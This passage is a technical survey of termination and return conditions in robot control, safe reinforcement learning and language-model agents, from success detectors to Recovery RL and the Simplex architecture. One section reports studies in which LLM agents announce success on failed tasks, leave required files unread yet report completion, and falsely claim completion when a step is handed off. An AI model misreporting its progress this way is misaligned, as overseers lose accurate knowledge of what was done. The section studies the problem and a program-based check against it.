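Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, compared recognition with simpler rules in one system. A planner, which is a model that handles images and text, writes a short command such as "put the banana in the bowl". A second model turns the command and the camera images into movements. Hu and colleagues tried three rules for returning control to the planner:

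- a timer, which returns control after 8 seconds;
- a forecast, in which the planner states along with each command how long it should take;
- a success detector, which checks whether the robot has carried out the command.

Everything else stayed the same. Each figure below is a success rate over five simulated tasks with 200 trials each:

| Ending rule | Short tasks (%) | Long tasks (%) | Tasks with indirect instructions (%) |
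|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 75.8 | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Forecast | 72.2 | 43.5 | 72.3 |
| Success detector | 74.7 | 57.4 | 80.9 |

The detector helped on tasks where the robot had to chain or interpret commands, but made no real difference on short tasks. The forecast did worst, probably because the movements vary too much between attempts for their length to be predictable. The timer was competitive. Hu and colleagues recommend intervals of 4 to 8 seconds, since longer ones led to timeouts on tasks with several steps and shorter ones require many more calls to the planner.

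The detector was a language model with unusually good information: the simulator's record of which objects were touching. "Pick up", for example, counted as done when the object touched the gripper and no longer touched the table. On a real two-armed robot, a system with an image-only detector put 12 of 15 fruits on the right plates, compared with 9 of 15 for a system with a timer. The two systems also differed in other components, so the detector may account for only some of that gain.

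Hu and colleagues then added errors to the detector's answers at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10%, performance did not fall. At higher rates, false reports of success reduced performance severely, because the planner moved on to the next command before the last one was finished, while missed successes reduced it only moderately. Hu and colleagues caution that their errors were independent from one check to the next, so a detector that missed a success would probably detect it soon afterwards. Real detectors tend to miss the same success repeatedly.

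Repeated checking explains much of the asymmetry. Suppose a detector checks ten times a second during a danger that lasts 30 seconds, and wrongly reports the all-clear in 1% of checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through all 300 checks without a false all-clear is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A detector that misses half of all true endings delays the exit by only one check on average. Requiring three positive checks in a row reduces the chance of a false ending to about 0.03%. These calculations don't hold when errors are correlated, as with a smeared camera lens, which may cause the same error in all 300 checks.

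### A reached goal can be a bad place to start from

When a behaviour ends, whatever runs next also has to start from the resulting state. After learning one skill, the method in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) runs it many times, saves the state at each successful finish, and trains the next skill from those states. In use, a monitor checks the current skill's termination condition and starts the next skill when the condition is met. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a learned estimate of progress. When the estimate reaches its highest level, the agent discards the movement it was about to make, records the step as complete, and observes the scene again under the next instruction.

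If designers train skills separately, one skill may cause the next to fail even when its ending is correctly recognised. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied chains of three simulated kitchen skills. In the ten chains that failed most often, each skill succeeded in 79% of attempts on average when it started from its usual conditions. In sequence, 88.5% of runs completed the first skill, 34.3% the first two and 7.6% all three. Returning the arm to its usual position made little difference, because the failures came from changes in the scene, such as a drawer that one skill had correctly opened but the next had only ever encountered closed.

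Their fallback is a learned restoration policy that takes over when progress stalls and tries to return the drawer to its original position. It stops when the drawer is within a small tolerance of that position or after 150 steps, and then the interrupted skill resumes. This raised the share of complete chains from 7.6% to 26.5%. Resetting the arm and retrying gave 12.9%, and restoring the scene perfectly, which only a simulator can do, gave 51.8%.

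Wagh and colleagues say such an exit condition makes sense only when the change is a side effect, the robot can undo it, and the designer knows which state to restore. If the next skill is to put a bowl in the drawer, a fallback that closes the drawer reaches its own goal but ruins the task.

### Knowing when enough is known

Language-model agents must also decide when to stop gathering information. They answer wrongly if they stop asking questions too early, and waste time or lose track of what matters if they stop too late. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to recognise when it has enough information.

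The main experiment uses simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After each question and answer, a separate diagnostic model diagnoses the illness 50 times from the conversation so far, and the share of correct diagnoses is the label for that point. The training examples come from conversations in which a single answer raises this share by at least 50 percentage points.

1. The conversation up to and including that answer becomes an example of when to stop.
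2. A language model replaces the last question with a different one, and repeats this until the share of correct diagnoses is below 30%. The altered conversation becomes an example of when to continue.
3. A language model writes an explanation of why stopping or continuing is right in each case.
4. The model in training learns to produce the explanation and then the decision.

The two conversations in a pair are equally long and nearly identical, so the model can't infer the right answer from length or tone. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data, the model did rely on length, and its tendency to stop rose steadily as the conversation went on, regardless of what the patient had said. After training on the pairs, this tendency rose sharply when the patient gave an answer that made a diagnosis possible.

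On new medical cases, the CaRT model chose stopping points where diagnoses were correct more often than at those chosen by the untrained model or the ordinarily fine-tuned one. It also showed the largest improvement over a rule that stops after a fixed number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which it was not trained on. A version for mathematics, which decides when to stop reasoning, solved more 2025 AIME competition problems than the alternatives while producing less text.

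The effect of the written explanations is less clear. Liu and colleagues tested whether models could tell 102 original and altered conversations apart. The model trained on pairs without explanations was right 85% of the time, and the full CaRT model was right 66% of the time. They suggest that the first model had overfitted, since a simple classifier built on the full model's internal activity did better on held-out conversations, at 77% against 65%. That comparison used about 30 conversations, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

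As in *ReinforceGen*, the labels record the outcome of stopping at a given point. The agent therefore learns to stop when it has enough information for the particular diagnostic model that takes over. A stronger model might need only three questions where this one needs six, in which case the agent would stop later than necessary.

### When the agent's own statement ends the task

Many deployed agents have no separate recogniser. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, surveyed 17 widely used frameworks for building language-model agents. In 13, the model itself signals when to stop by writing an agreed phrase, calling a special "finish" tool, or replying without calling any tool. In three, ordinary program code decides from the recorded state of the task or from a limit on the number of rounds. The documentation for the remaining framework did not make clear what stops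 the agent. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage rather than at random, so the count shows that the practice is common but does not give its exact share.

Wang and colleagues also tested how accurately models report their own progress. In simulated telephone-company support, each message to the customer had to end with a label for the current stage of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right label in at least 87% of cases before acting and after finishing, but in at most 12% in between. Most of the wrong labels named an earlier stage, and 10% to 18% marked the task complete too soon. The newer GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task, once they ignored a formatting error, but it labelled only 48% of finished tasks as finished, which would produce late exits.

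In an experiment directly relevant to handing work over, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the model needed and told it that another system was responsible for the remaining step. The task was still unfinished, but the rate of false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

The same two errors appear in simulated homes. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored 20 models separately on whether they achieved a task and whether they then ended it with a correct report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B both reached the goal in about 40% of 1,000 episodes. Doubao-Seed-1.8 then reported correctly in nearly all of these, for an overall score of 37.1%, while InternVL3.5-38B scored 17.4% because it often carried on until its steps ran out. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet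 4 had more trouble with unsupported reports. Feedback on whether each action had worked helped most models carry out the tasks, but it improved final reports only for models that already based them on what they had achieved.

False reports of success are also common among failures. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents that give an explicit completion signal announced success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. Asking another language model to judge is a weak remedy, because the judges took long and complicated series of actions as evidence of success. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewing a set of files left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and for every model most of those runs ended in a misleading report.

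### A certificate that another program checks

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) describes evidence-carrying termination, a method that lets an agent propose stopping but not make the decision. It uses three documents. A task contract, which the agent cannot edit, lists every answer the task requires, the entities and dates it must cover, and the calculations the agent may use. A ledger holds a receipt for each tool call, recording its result, its scope and whether it succeeded. To propose stopping, the agent submits a certificate that links each answer to receipts and to a calculation.

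An ordinary program with no language model then checks the certificate. It confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, that no required answer is missing, and that every cited receipt exists, records a successful call and has the right scope. Finally, it repeats each calculation. If any check fails, the agent has to continue and receives a code for the reason.

Suppose the task is to find two shops' combined sales for March. The agent gives a total of 215 and cites one receipt for 120 and another for 95. The program adds the two figures, gets 215, and lets the agent stop. The program would not let the agent stop if it had given a total of 225, if one receipt were for April, or if both receipts were from the same shop.

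Liu built 48 artificial tasks of six types, including lookups, totals, rankings and comparisons over time. Each has one sound version and eight faulty ones:

- a claim of completion with no answers behind it;
- evidence about the wrong entity;
- a tool error hidden inside an apparently successful call;
- the wrong entity or date range;
- a missing answer;
- a figure altered after retrieval;
- a reference to a receipt that does not exist;
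- a repeated call when a way to recover is available.

On the 36 tasks that Liu held back for testing, the program approved all 36 sound versions and none of the 288 faulty ones. The main comparison, a completion check from an existing agent system, approved 252 of the faulty versions. Liu calls this check a termination critic, but it is unrelated to the 2019 method. A language model that read the full record of each run approved 56 faulty versions but also rejected half of the sound ones.

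Liu acknowledges that the faults match the checks closely, which favours the program. A second experiment let agents keep working after a refusal, on new tasks that included a few kinds of fault outside the original eight. From 66 unfinished starting points, agents with the certificate check never stopped without support, whereas agents under the existing system's full controller did so 40 times. When starts from finished work are also included, agents with the certificate check reached supported answers in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 of 132 for agents under the full controller.

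Both groups completed all 66 runs that began with the work already done. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 31 supported completions from the unfinished starts with the certificate check and 26 without it. The other 35 certificate runs did not finish within their limit of four decisions. The check therefore turned a few false endings into correct ones, but most became runs that did not finish. This trade-off is worthwhile if a person picks up the unfinished cases, but not if a fallback simply keeps running. The check also added about 0.9 decisions and 4,650 tokens (word fragments that the model processes) per run.

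A certificate proves only that the recorded evidence supports the answer under the contract. If the contract omits a requirement, or the software that writes the ledger records something false, the program will approve a wrong ending.

### Recognising that a danger is over

All of these methods start from a goal that can be stated in advance, such as a nut on a peg, a known diagnosis or the sum of two figures. Some fallbacks have such goals, like a closed drawer or a drone back on its landing pad. Many others exist only to get the agent through a danger. Their natural goal is for the danger to be over, which is much harder to label.

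A simulator can check the current positions of two objects to confirm that a part is inserted, but judging that a danger is over requires some prediction. Whether a robot can safely go back to work on a wet floor depends on how fast the nominal policy will drive. The same floor may therefore need different labels for a cautious policy and a fast one, and the label would have to change whenever the nominal policy did.

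Success usually leaves something to detect, but the end of a danger is often the absence of something, such as smoke. A camera that no longer shows smoke may be facing the wrong way. A certificate can partly solve this problem, for example by requiring a gas reading below the limit from every room within the last minute. The checking program can verify that the readings exist, are recent and cover every room, but the contract's author must already know that low gas readings mean the building is safe, because the program can't verify that.

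The labels an agent gets from experience are also uneven. An agent that returns too early finds out when it encounters the danger, but one that stays in its fallback for an hour never learns that it could have returned after five minutes, because it did not try. A cautious agent's records therefore contain few examples of safe early returns, and a classifier trained on them may be similarly cautious.

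*ReinforceGen* and *CaRT* suggest getting round the labelling problem by labelling each state according to what happens after stopping there. A designer could save many states from a simulated fallback, hand control to the nominal policy in each, and record whether an accident follows. The quality of the labels would depend on how long the designer watches for an accident and which hazards they simulate. A classifier trained this way estimates the chance of a later accident if the nominal policy takes over, rather than recognising a finished goal, which makes it similar to a safety critic.

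## Returning when predicted danger falls

A fallback that only has to get an agent through a danger can end once the danger is low enough. In safe reinforcement learning, a safety critic measures the danger by estimating the risk of later violations. A recovery policy acts while this estimate is high, and the nominal policy resumes when it drops. The agent needs only a signal that marks violations, such as collisions, and enough examples to learn to predict them, so the designer doesn't have to define safety in any other way.

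Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, built a version of this design that several later methods copy or revise.

### Predicting a violation

Let c be 1 in a state that violates the safety constraint and 0 in any other state. An episode ends at the first violation. The critic's value for taking action a in state s follows a Bellman equation, which defines the value at one step through the value at the next:

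Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent takes there. To train the critic, the program computes the right-hand side from what happened after each recorded step, then adjusts the network to bring its estimate closer to that value.

If γ_risk were 1, Q_risk would be the probability that a violation ever happens. With a smaller γ_risk, later violations count for less. At 0.8, a collision that is certain to happen gives a Q_risk of 0.8 if it is one step away, 0.64 at two steps and 0.51 at three.

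At every step the nominal policy, which Thananjeyan and colleagues call the task policy, proposes an action. If Q_risk for that action is at most a threshold ε, the agent carries it out. Otherwise the recovery policy picks the action.

Because of the discount, a low score can mean either that a violation is unlikely or that it is some way off, so the threshold is not a simple probability cutoff. The threshold and discount together determine how far ahead an inevitable violation can be and still keep the recovery policy in charge. The last column of the table below follows from the published settings. The table's last row comes from *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which rebuilt Recovery RL for simulated driving.

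| Task | γ_risk | ε | Furthest certain violation above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |
| Simulated driving | 0.99 | 0.1 | 229 steps |

In the maze, an agent that is certain to hit a wall in three steps has an estimated risk of only 0.125, which is below the threshold, so the nominal policy regains control. Raising γ_risk makes the critic give more weight to distant collisions, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too high, high risk estimates spread over so many states that the critic can hardly tell safe states from unsafe ones.

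### Training the critic and the two policies

Recovery RL needs examples of violations before the agent starts its task. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For tasks with blocks, they guided a gripper towards its target and added random errors to its movements once it was close. The data sets held between 6,000 and 20,000 steps. The physical robot's data set had 6,000, of which 649 included a violation.

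These examples show how an agent gets into danger but not how the nominal policy performs after a recovery, because that policy has not started learning. The critic can learn about returning control to the nominal policy only later, as the agent's own experience updates it throughout training.

The recovery policy learns to choose actions that minimize Q_risk. In the model-free version, a network adjusts its actions directly to lower the critic's estimate. In the model-based version, the agent also learns to predict the next state, and plans 5 to 15 steps ahead to minimize total risk.

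Recovery RL trains the nominal policy on the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy overrides it. Suppose a robot faces a wall, the nominal policy proposes "forward", and the recovery policy backs the robot away instead. Recovery RL records "forward" along with the state and reward that followed, so the nominal policy learns that proposing "forward" here moves the robot backward and earns no reward. If "back" were recorded instead, the nominal policy would learn nothing about "forward" and might keep proposing it indefinitely. The critic and the recovery policy train on the action the robot took.

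In effect, the recovery policy becomes part of the nominal policy's environment. This also trains the nominal policy to resume from the states where recoveries leave it. Without the relabelling, the agent rarely completed a task that required pulling a block out from among others.

### Results from 2020

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe-learning methods on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations over all of training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. Only the model-based version of Recovery RL did well on the two block tasks, perhaps because planning compensates for errors in the critic.

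The physical test used a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to bring its tool within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles. Its only view of the scene came from an overhead camera. Recovery RL's ratio over three runs was about three times that of the next best method.

The ratio of successes to violations exaggerates differences when violations are rare, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size. The program adds 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so 100 successes give a ratio of 101 with no violations and about 20 with four.

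Performance fell sharply when the critic and recovery policy started without training on the early examples, and much less when they trained on those examples but stopped learning afterward. In the block task, 1,000 example steps worked about as well as 20,000.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded which policy was in charge when violations happened. The figures are the share that occurred under the recovery policy:

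| Task | Model-free (%) | Model-based (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83 | 86 |
| Maze, from images | 72 | 58 |
| Block extraction | 95 | 98 |
| Block extraction with a moving obstacle | 55 | 27 |
| Surgical robot | 0 | – |

In most failures on the first three tasks, the agent did not recover, in some cases because the critic detected the danger too late. On the surgical robot, every violation happened under the nominal policy. Such a violation can happen because the critic missed the danger and recovery never started, or because the critic wrongly predicted that the danger had passed. The published figures don't separate these two causes, so they can't be used to judge how well the method decides when to return to the nominal policy.

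### One test for entry and exit

Recovery RL has no separate exit condition. The agent applies the same test at every step, whichever policy acted last, and control returns at the first step whose proposed action passes. Written as an option, the recovery policy has this termination function:

β(s) = the probability that the nominal policy proposes an action in s with Q_risk(s, a) ≤ ε

The exit therefore depends on the proposed action as well as the state. During training the nominal policy chooses partly at random, so control can return because the agent has reached a safer state or because the policy proposed a less risky action. If one proposal in ten passes in some region, an agent that spends ten steps there has a 65% chance of returning to the nominal policy. This does no harm if the critic is right, because the approved action is low in risk, but with a noisy critic the first underestimate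 ends the recovery. Recovery RL reduces this problem by training two copies of the critic and using the higher estimate.

The test also has no memory. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and the critic gives the nominal policy's proposals these scores at four successive steps:

| Step | Estimated risk | Policy in control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | Recovery |
| 2 | 0.28 | Nominal |
| 3 | 0.33 | Recovery |
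| 4 | 0.27 | Nominal |

The controller changes at every step, even though the estimates stay within 0.05 of the threshold. With hysteresis, such as an exit threshold of 0.20, the recovery policy would stay in control for all four readings.

*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes this chattering in a simulated robot whose target lies behind an obstacle. The nominal policy drives the robot towards the target and the recovery policy drives it away from the obstacle, so it moves back and forth at the edge of the risky zone. It can get stuck there even after training has converged. When the target lies away from the obstacle, both policies drive the robot in the same direction and the problem disappears.

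Wang and colleagues' remedy changes what the nominal policy proposes and keeps the exit test the same. In risky states, the nominal policy earns extra reward for proposing actions that point in the same direction as the recovery policy's, and loses reward for opposing them. They then tested the nominal policies with the recovery policy switched off, averaging ten runs. The safest version reduced the cost of violations from 8.0 to 4.3, while its reward fell from 23.7 to 22.2. With the recovery policy active during training, the ratio of average reward to average cost barely changed, from 2.56 to 2.68. They measured rewards and violations but not how often the robot got stuck, so the effect on chattering is unknown.

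### Low risk and readiness to continue

The critic predicts only violations, so it assigns a risk close to zero to a robot that stands still in an empty corner or wanders without ever finding its target. The test hands control back in both cases, even if the nominal policy has never started from the robot's current state and hasn't learned to reach the goal from there. The filter that Zhou and colleagues added to their robot's stages accounted for this by predicting success on the rest of the task.

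Recovery RL's critic also learns from the agent's combined behaviour, in which the recovery policy can step in again. A low score can mean that the nominal policy will behave well, or that it will head straight back towards the obstacle and the recovery policy will intervene. An agent that switches between the two policies forever without a collision has a true risk of zero, so even a perfect critic's score would not reveal the problem.

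Practice during training helps the nominal policy resume after a recovery, as long as later recoveries end in states similar to those it practiced from. Returning the agent to its usual starting states is a more thorough solution, because the nominal policy has already learned to act there. Thananjeyan and colleagues reject full resets as often impractical or inefficient, and aim for a nearby safe state instead. This shortens recoveries but requires the nominal policy to handle more unfamiliar states.

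Some methods assume that an episode ends at the first violation. Zhang and colleagues found that driving agents could hardly learn useful skills under this assumption, so they let episodes continue after violations. They also trained the critic for the first fifth of training before using it to decide who was in control.

### Comparing the risk with the fallback's own

An absolute threshold can keep a fallback running where it does no good. If a collision is almost unavoidable, every action scores above 0.30, including the fallback's, and control never returns. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, propose a method called SAILR that compares two risks:

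A_risk(s, a) = Q_risk(s, a) − Q_risk(s, fallback)

The fallback intervenes only if the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback exceeds the risk of following the fallback at once by more than a margin η. This difference resembles the option advantage, with risk in place of reward.

Suppose η is 0.05. If the proposed action has a risk of 0.38 and the fallback has a risk of 0.36, SAILR allows the proposed action because the difference is less than η, while a fixed threshold of 0.30 would block it. If the risks are 0.20 and 0.01, SAILR intervenes, even though the proposed action's risk is below the fixed threshold. As an exit condition, the rule would end a fallback once it no longer reduced risk by more than η.

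When the fallback intervenes in SAILR, it guides the real agent to safety, but the learner's episode ends at the intervention with a penalty of −1. The nominal policy learns to avoid triggering interventions, and the designer removes the fallback after training, so SAILR needs no rule for handing control back. However, the nominal policy is not trained on the states where the fallback leaves the agent, so it would be poorly prepared to resume control if a designer kept the fallback.

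Wagener and colleagues prove a bound on the risk of the learned policy acting alone:

risk of learned policy ≤ estimated risk of fallback from the start + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + ε

Here σ allows for risk estimates that are too low, γ is the discount factor, and ε is now the gap between the learned policy's return and the best possible return in the modified task. The proof assumes that the agent can't leave an unsafe state and earns nothing there. The bound is useful only if the fallback is safe from the starting states, though it need not be safe everywhere. Every state must also have at least one action that doesn't trigger an intervention. Otherwise the best plan may be to collect reward first and accept the penalty later.

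The bound is useful only when the margin and the shortfall ε are very small. At γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound, which then allows any level of risk, while a margin of 0.0001 adds 0.01. The shortfall must also be small relative to the return. Rewards of up to 1 per step give returns of up to 100, and a policy that falls short by 1 has no guarantee.

A matching bound on lost reward grows with the chance that the best policy would have triggered the fallback, because the learner never observes what would have happened past the point of intervention.

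On a simulated point robot and a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, SAILR had far fewer violations during training than three standard methods. On half-cheetah it had orders of magnitude fewer, and after training it performed comparably to CPO, one of the three. One version of SAILR used a simple rule based on the predicted height of part of the robot's body. It had no violations during training, but the nominal policy was consistently unsafe without the fallback. Wagener and colleagues think this was because in some states every action led to an intervention.

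### Budgeting the risk of each return

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) keeps the two policies of Recovery RL but changes the training and the test for switching between them. The fallback learns to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and a late violation counts as much as an early one. At step t, the agent takes the nominal policy's action only if the risk of taking it and following the fallback from then on is below a limit ε_t.

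RECREG estimates whether the fallback could still rescue the agent after one more step under the nominal policy. Recovery RL's critic includes the nominal policy's later mistakes, which Goodall and Belardinelli argue can make it intervene more than necessary. But when Wang and colleagues compared three danger measures, a critic trained on random behaviour did best, and the recovery policy's own risk estimate did worst on both reward and violations. This may be because a policy that avoids obstacles gathers too little data near them for accurate risk estimates there. The experiment covered only one navigation task, and the argument for RECREG assumes that the estimates have become accurate.

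The second change in RECREG is to set the value of a rejected action to zero. Under Recovery RL, a rejected action gets its value from what the recovery policy then achieves, so the nominal policy can keep proposing it if the recovery happens to lead somewhere useful. With the value set to zero, the nominal policy learns to prefer actions that pass the test, and it can regain control as soon as such an action exists. This works only if rewards are never negative, as the proof assumes. If each step gives a reward of −1, a safe action might have a value of −12, and the nominal policy would prefer a rejected action, valued at zero.

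The safety theorem bounds the total chance of a violation at ε if the fallback's risk from every starting state is below ε and the per-step limits ε_t add up to at most ε. Each step under the nominal policy uses some of this risk budget. If the total limit is 5% over 400 steps, an equal split allows a risk of only 0.0125% per step. For tasks with no fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest limits that shrink with the square of the step number, so the limit for a return at step 100 is 10,000 times as strict as at step 1. The same level of danger can therefore permit a return early in a run but not later. They also describe a less wasteful scheme that deducts only the immediate risk of each step from the budget.

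The bound needs correcting because it omits the fallback's risk at the start. Suppose ε is 0.05, with a limit of 0.025 for each of two steps. The first step has a 4% chance of a violation whatever the agent does, so the test rejects the nominal policy's action and the fallback acts. On the second step, the fallback would have no risk, but the nominal policy's action passes the test with a risk of 2.4%. The total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.024, or about 6.3%, which exceeds ε even though all the theorem's conditions hold. The fallback's risk at the start plus the sum of the limits is a valid bound, so a designer has to keep this total below ε.

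If the agent knows exactly how the environment behaves, the guarantee holds from the first step of training. If it has to estimate this from experience, the guarantee holds only after it has visited every combination of state and action often enough. For a grid of 400 cells with the limit of 0.0125%, the formula gives about 400 billion visits to each combination, before constant and logarithmic factors. A third version learns the risks directly, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of endless training. The convergence proof for both learned versions relies on the agent trying every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous actions the test is meant to block.

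Goodall and Belardinelli tested the two learned versions on nine small tasks, with ten runs each. Both met the safety target on the four tasks where it was 95% or 96%. On the five tasks with a 99% target, each version's average safety rate met the target on only one. Most misses were small, but in Mini Pacman the version that learns risks directly was safe in 89.4% of episodes. The version that estimates the environment was safe in 98.4%, but its return was 0.06, compared with 0.91 for the version that learns risks directly.

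RECREG also accepts safety rules that depend on history, so a designer can make the exit condition depend on what happened earlier. In one grid task, an agent that enters a certain kind of cell must reach another kind within ten steps and stay there for two steps. A similar rule could count leaving a refuge too early as a violation, and the test would then keep the agent in the refuge.

For larger problems, the agent learns a model of its environment and simulates 512 possible futures of 30 or 50 steps before each action. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG scored 2,700 with 2.5 violations per 10,000 steps, compared with 2,440 and 17.9 for the same learning system without a safety filter. AMBS, an earlier filter also by Goodall and Belardinelli, scored 2,480 with 2.0 violations, but with five runs each it is hard to tell which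 filter is better. These experiments used a fixed limit of 1% per step. Over an episode of up to 27,000 steps, the limits can add up to 270, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The evidence for safety is the measured violation rate.

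## Returning under a rule that can be proved

Recovery RL returns control when a learned estimate of danger falls below a threshold, so an error in the estimate can end the recovery too soon. Many control engineers would let a learned controller act freely only if they can check the rules for taking control away from it and giving it back. They can then leave the controller itself unverified.

Hobbs and colleagues give a practical reason for this view. A rule that only has to enforce safety is generally easier to verify than a controller that also has to perform well. Engineers also don't have to repeat the verification each time they change or retrain the controller.

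### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts:

- an advanced controller, which performs well but has no safety guarantee (the nominal policy);
- a baseline controller, a simple fallback that engineers have proved safe under stated conditions;
- a decision module, which determines which of the two is in control.

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system runs. Simplex remains a standard proposal, and Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models.

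The proof for the baseline covers only some states. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose baseline brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs this distance to stop:

d = v² / 2a

With a deceleration of 1.6 m/s², a rover moving at 0.8 m/s needs 0.2 m to stop. The baseline can prevent a collision only if the nearest obstacle is farther away than that. The states from which it can prevent a collision make up its recoverable region. A system can leave this region before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but which no controller can stop in time.

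Write b(s) for the baseline's action in state s, and f(s, a) for the state that follows action a. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states with two properties:

- R contains no unsafe state;
- if s is in R, then f(s, b(s)) is also in R.

The decision module accepts a proposed action only if it leads to a state in R. Otherwise the baseline acts, and its action also leads to a state in R. A system that starts in R therefore stays there, whatever the nominal policy proposes.

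This proof works for any exit condition, provided that the module checks every action the nominal policy takes. If control returns too early, the module rejects a later action and the baseline takes over again, so Phan and colleagues say that the choice of exit condition does not affect safety. In Simplex, it mainly affects how often control switches and whether the system finishes its task. Ending recovery too early is more dangerous in Recovery RL, because the same faulty estimate that ended the recovery is also used to detect the next danger.

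The guarantee depends on knowing the current state, the system's behaviour f and the region R. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers often can't compute R for a complex system, or can find only a small part of it. With a smaller region, the baseline takes over sooner and usually stays in control longer. Engineers can instead simulate the baseline from the current state and check that it reaches a known safe condition, such as a standstill. This is easier to compute, but the predictions become less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

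When a neural network infers the current state from camera images, that state is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues recommend that such a component report "unknown" when its operating assumptions fail, so that later components, which would include the exit condition, don't treat a guess as a fact.

### When the baseline keeps control

Phan and colleagues report that in the original Simplex designs, one unrecoverable action by the advanced controller left the baseline in control until someone manually re-enabled the advanced controller. This makes sense when testing new software, since such an action may reveal a fault that needs repair, but it is wasteful for a learned policy that makes an occasional mistake and could otherwise complete its task.

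Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched from unlatched systems. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the entry condition no longer holds, as Recovery RL does. A latched system waits for a separate release condition, such as spending a fixed time under the fallback, reaching a particular configuration, or a human operator's decision after assessing the problem. Traditional Simplex is a latched system that only a person can release.

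### Two tests for giving control back

The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues adds an automatic return to the nominal policy. While the nominal policy is in control, the decision module checks each proposed action and switches to the baseline if the action would take the system out of the recoverable region. While the baseline is in control, the module checks a separate return condition at every step and switches back when it holds.

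The return condition must not hold in any state where the module would reject an action, because the module does not separately check the first action after a return.

One of the two return conditions that Phan and colleagues propose is to simulate the nominal policy for the next T steps and return control only if the module would accept every action. The drone rule of Desai and colleagues instead requires the drone to stay safe over the next two intervals whatever the controller does. Phan and colleagues point out that this is more conservative, since it guards against actions the nominal policy might never take.

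The simulation needs a good model of the system, and a longer forecast is more prone to error. If the system is partly random, one simulated run is not enough, and the alternatives can require much more computation.

The other return condition is a minimum distance from the boundary where the module would switch to the baseline. For the rover, it is

l ≥ m × v_max × Δt + d_safe + d_brake + ε

Here l is the shortest distance any of the rover's sensors measures. The rover can travel at most v_max × Δt = 0.08 m in one step. It must keep a clearance d_safe of 0.2 m, and its stopping distance d_brake at top speed is also 0.2 m. The allowance ε of 0.01 m covers parts of obstacles that stick out between two sensor beams. With m = 5, the rover needs 0.81 m of free space before control returns.

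At top speed, the module switches to the baseline when the next action would leave less than 0.41 m. Even if the rover heads straight for an obstacle after the return, it takes five steps to cover the 0.40 m between the two limits. Phan and colleagues found that the exact size of the gap, or of T in the other test, had little effect on the system's behaviour.

The baseline must also be able to reach a state where the return condition holds. If the rover's baseline only braked, it could stop 0.3 m from an obstacle and stay there safely, never returning control. The actual baseline stops, turns to a random safe direction and drives that way until the return condition holds. If it gets too close to another obstacle, it brakes and tries again.

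### Retraining before the return

If control returns to an unchanged policy, the policy may repeat the mistake that triggered the fallback. The Neural Simplex Architecture therefore retrains the nominal policy while the baseline is in control:

1. The nominal policy proposes an action, which the system does not carry out.
2. A simulator predicts the state that would have followed.
3. The program gives the action a large penalty if it would have left the recoverable region, and an ordinary performance reward otherwise.
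4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy with this example.

The safety proof holds for any nominal policy, so the updated policy needs no new proof.

Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting states. The baseline took over in 456 runs and was in control for 70,974 steps, or about 156 per affected run. Test runs of the initially trained policy lasted 139 steps on average. The baseline's random choice of direction may be one reason it kept control for so long.

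They then tested the policy without the baseline on 1,000 starting states, using versions saved at different points in the retraining:

| Outcome of the run | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
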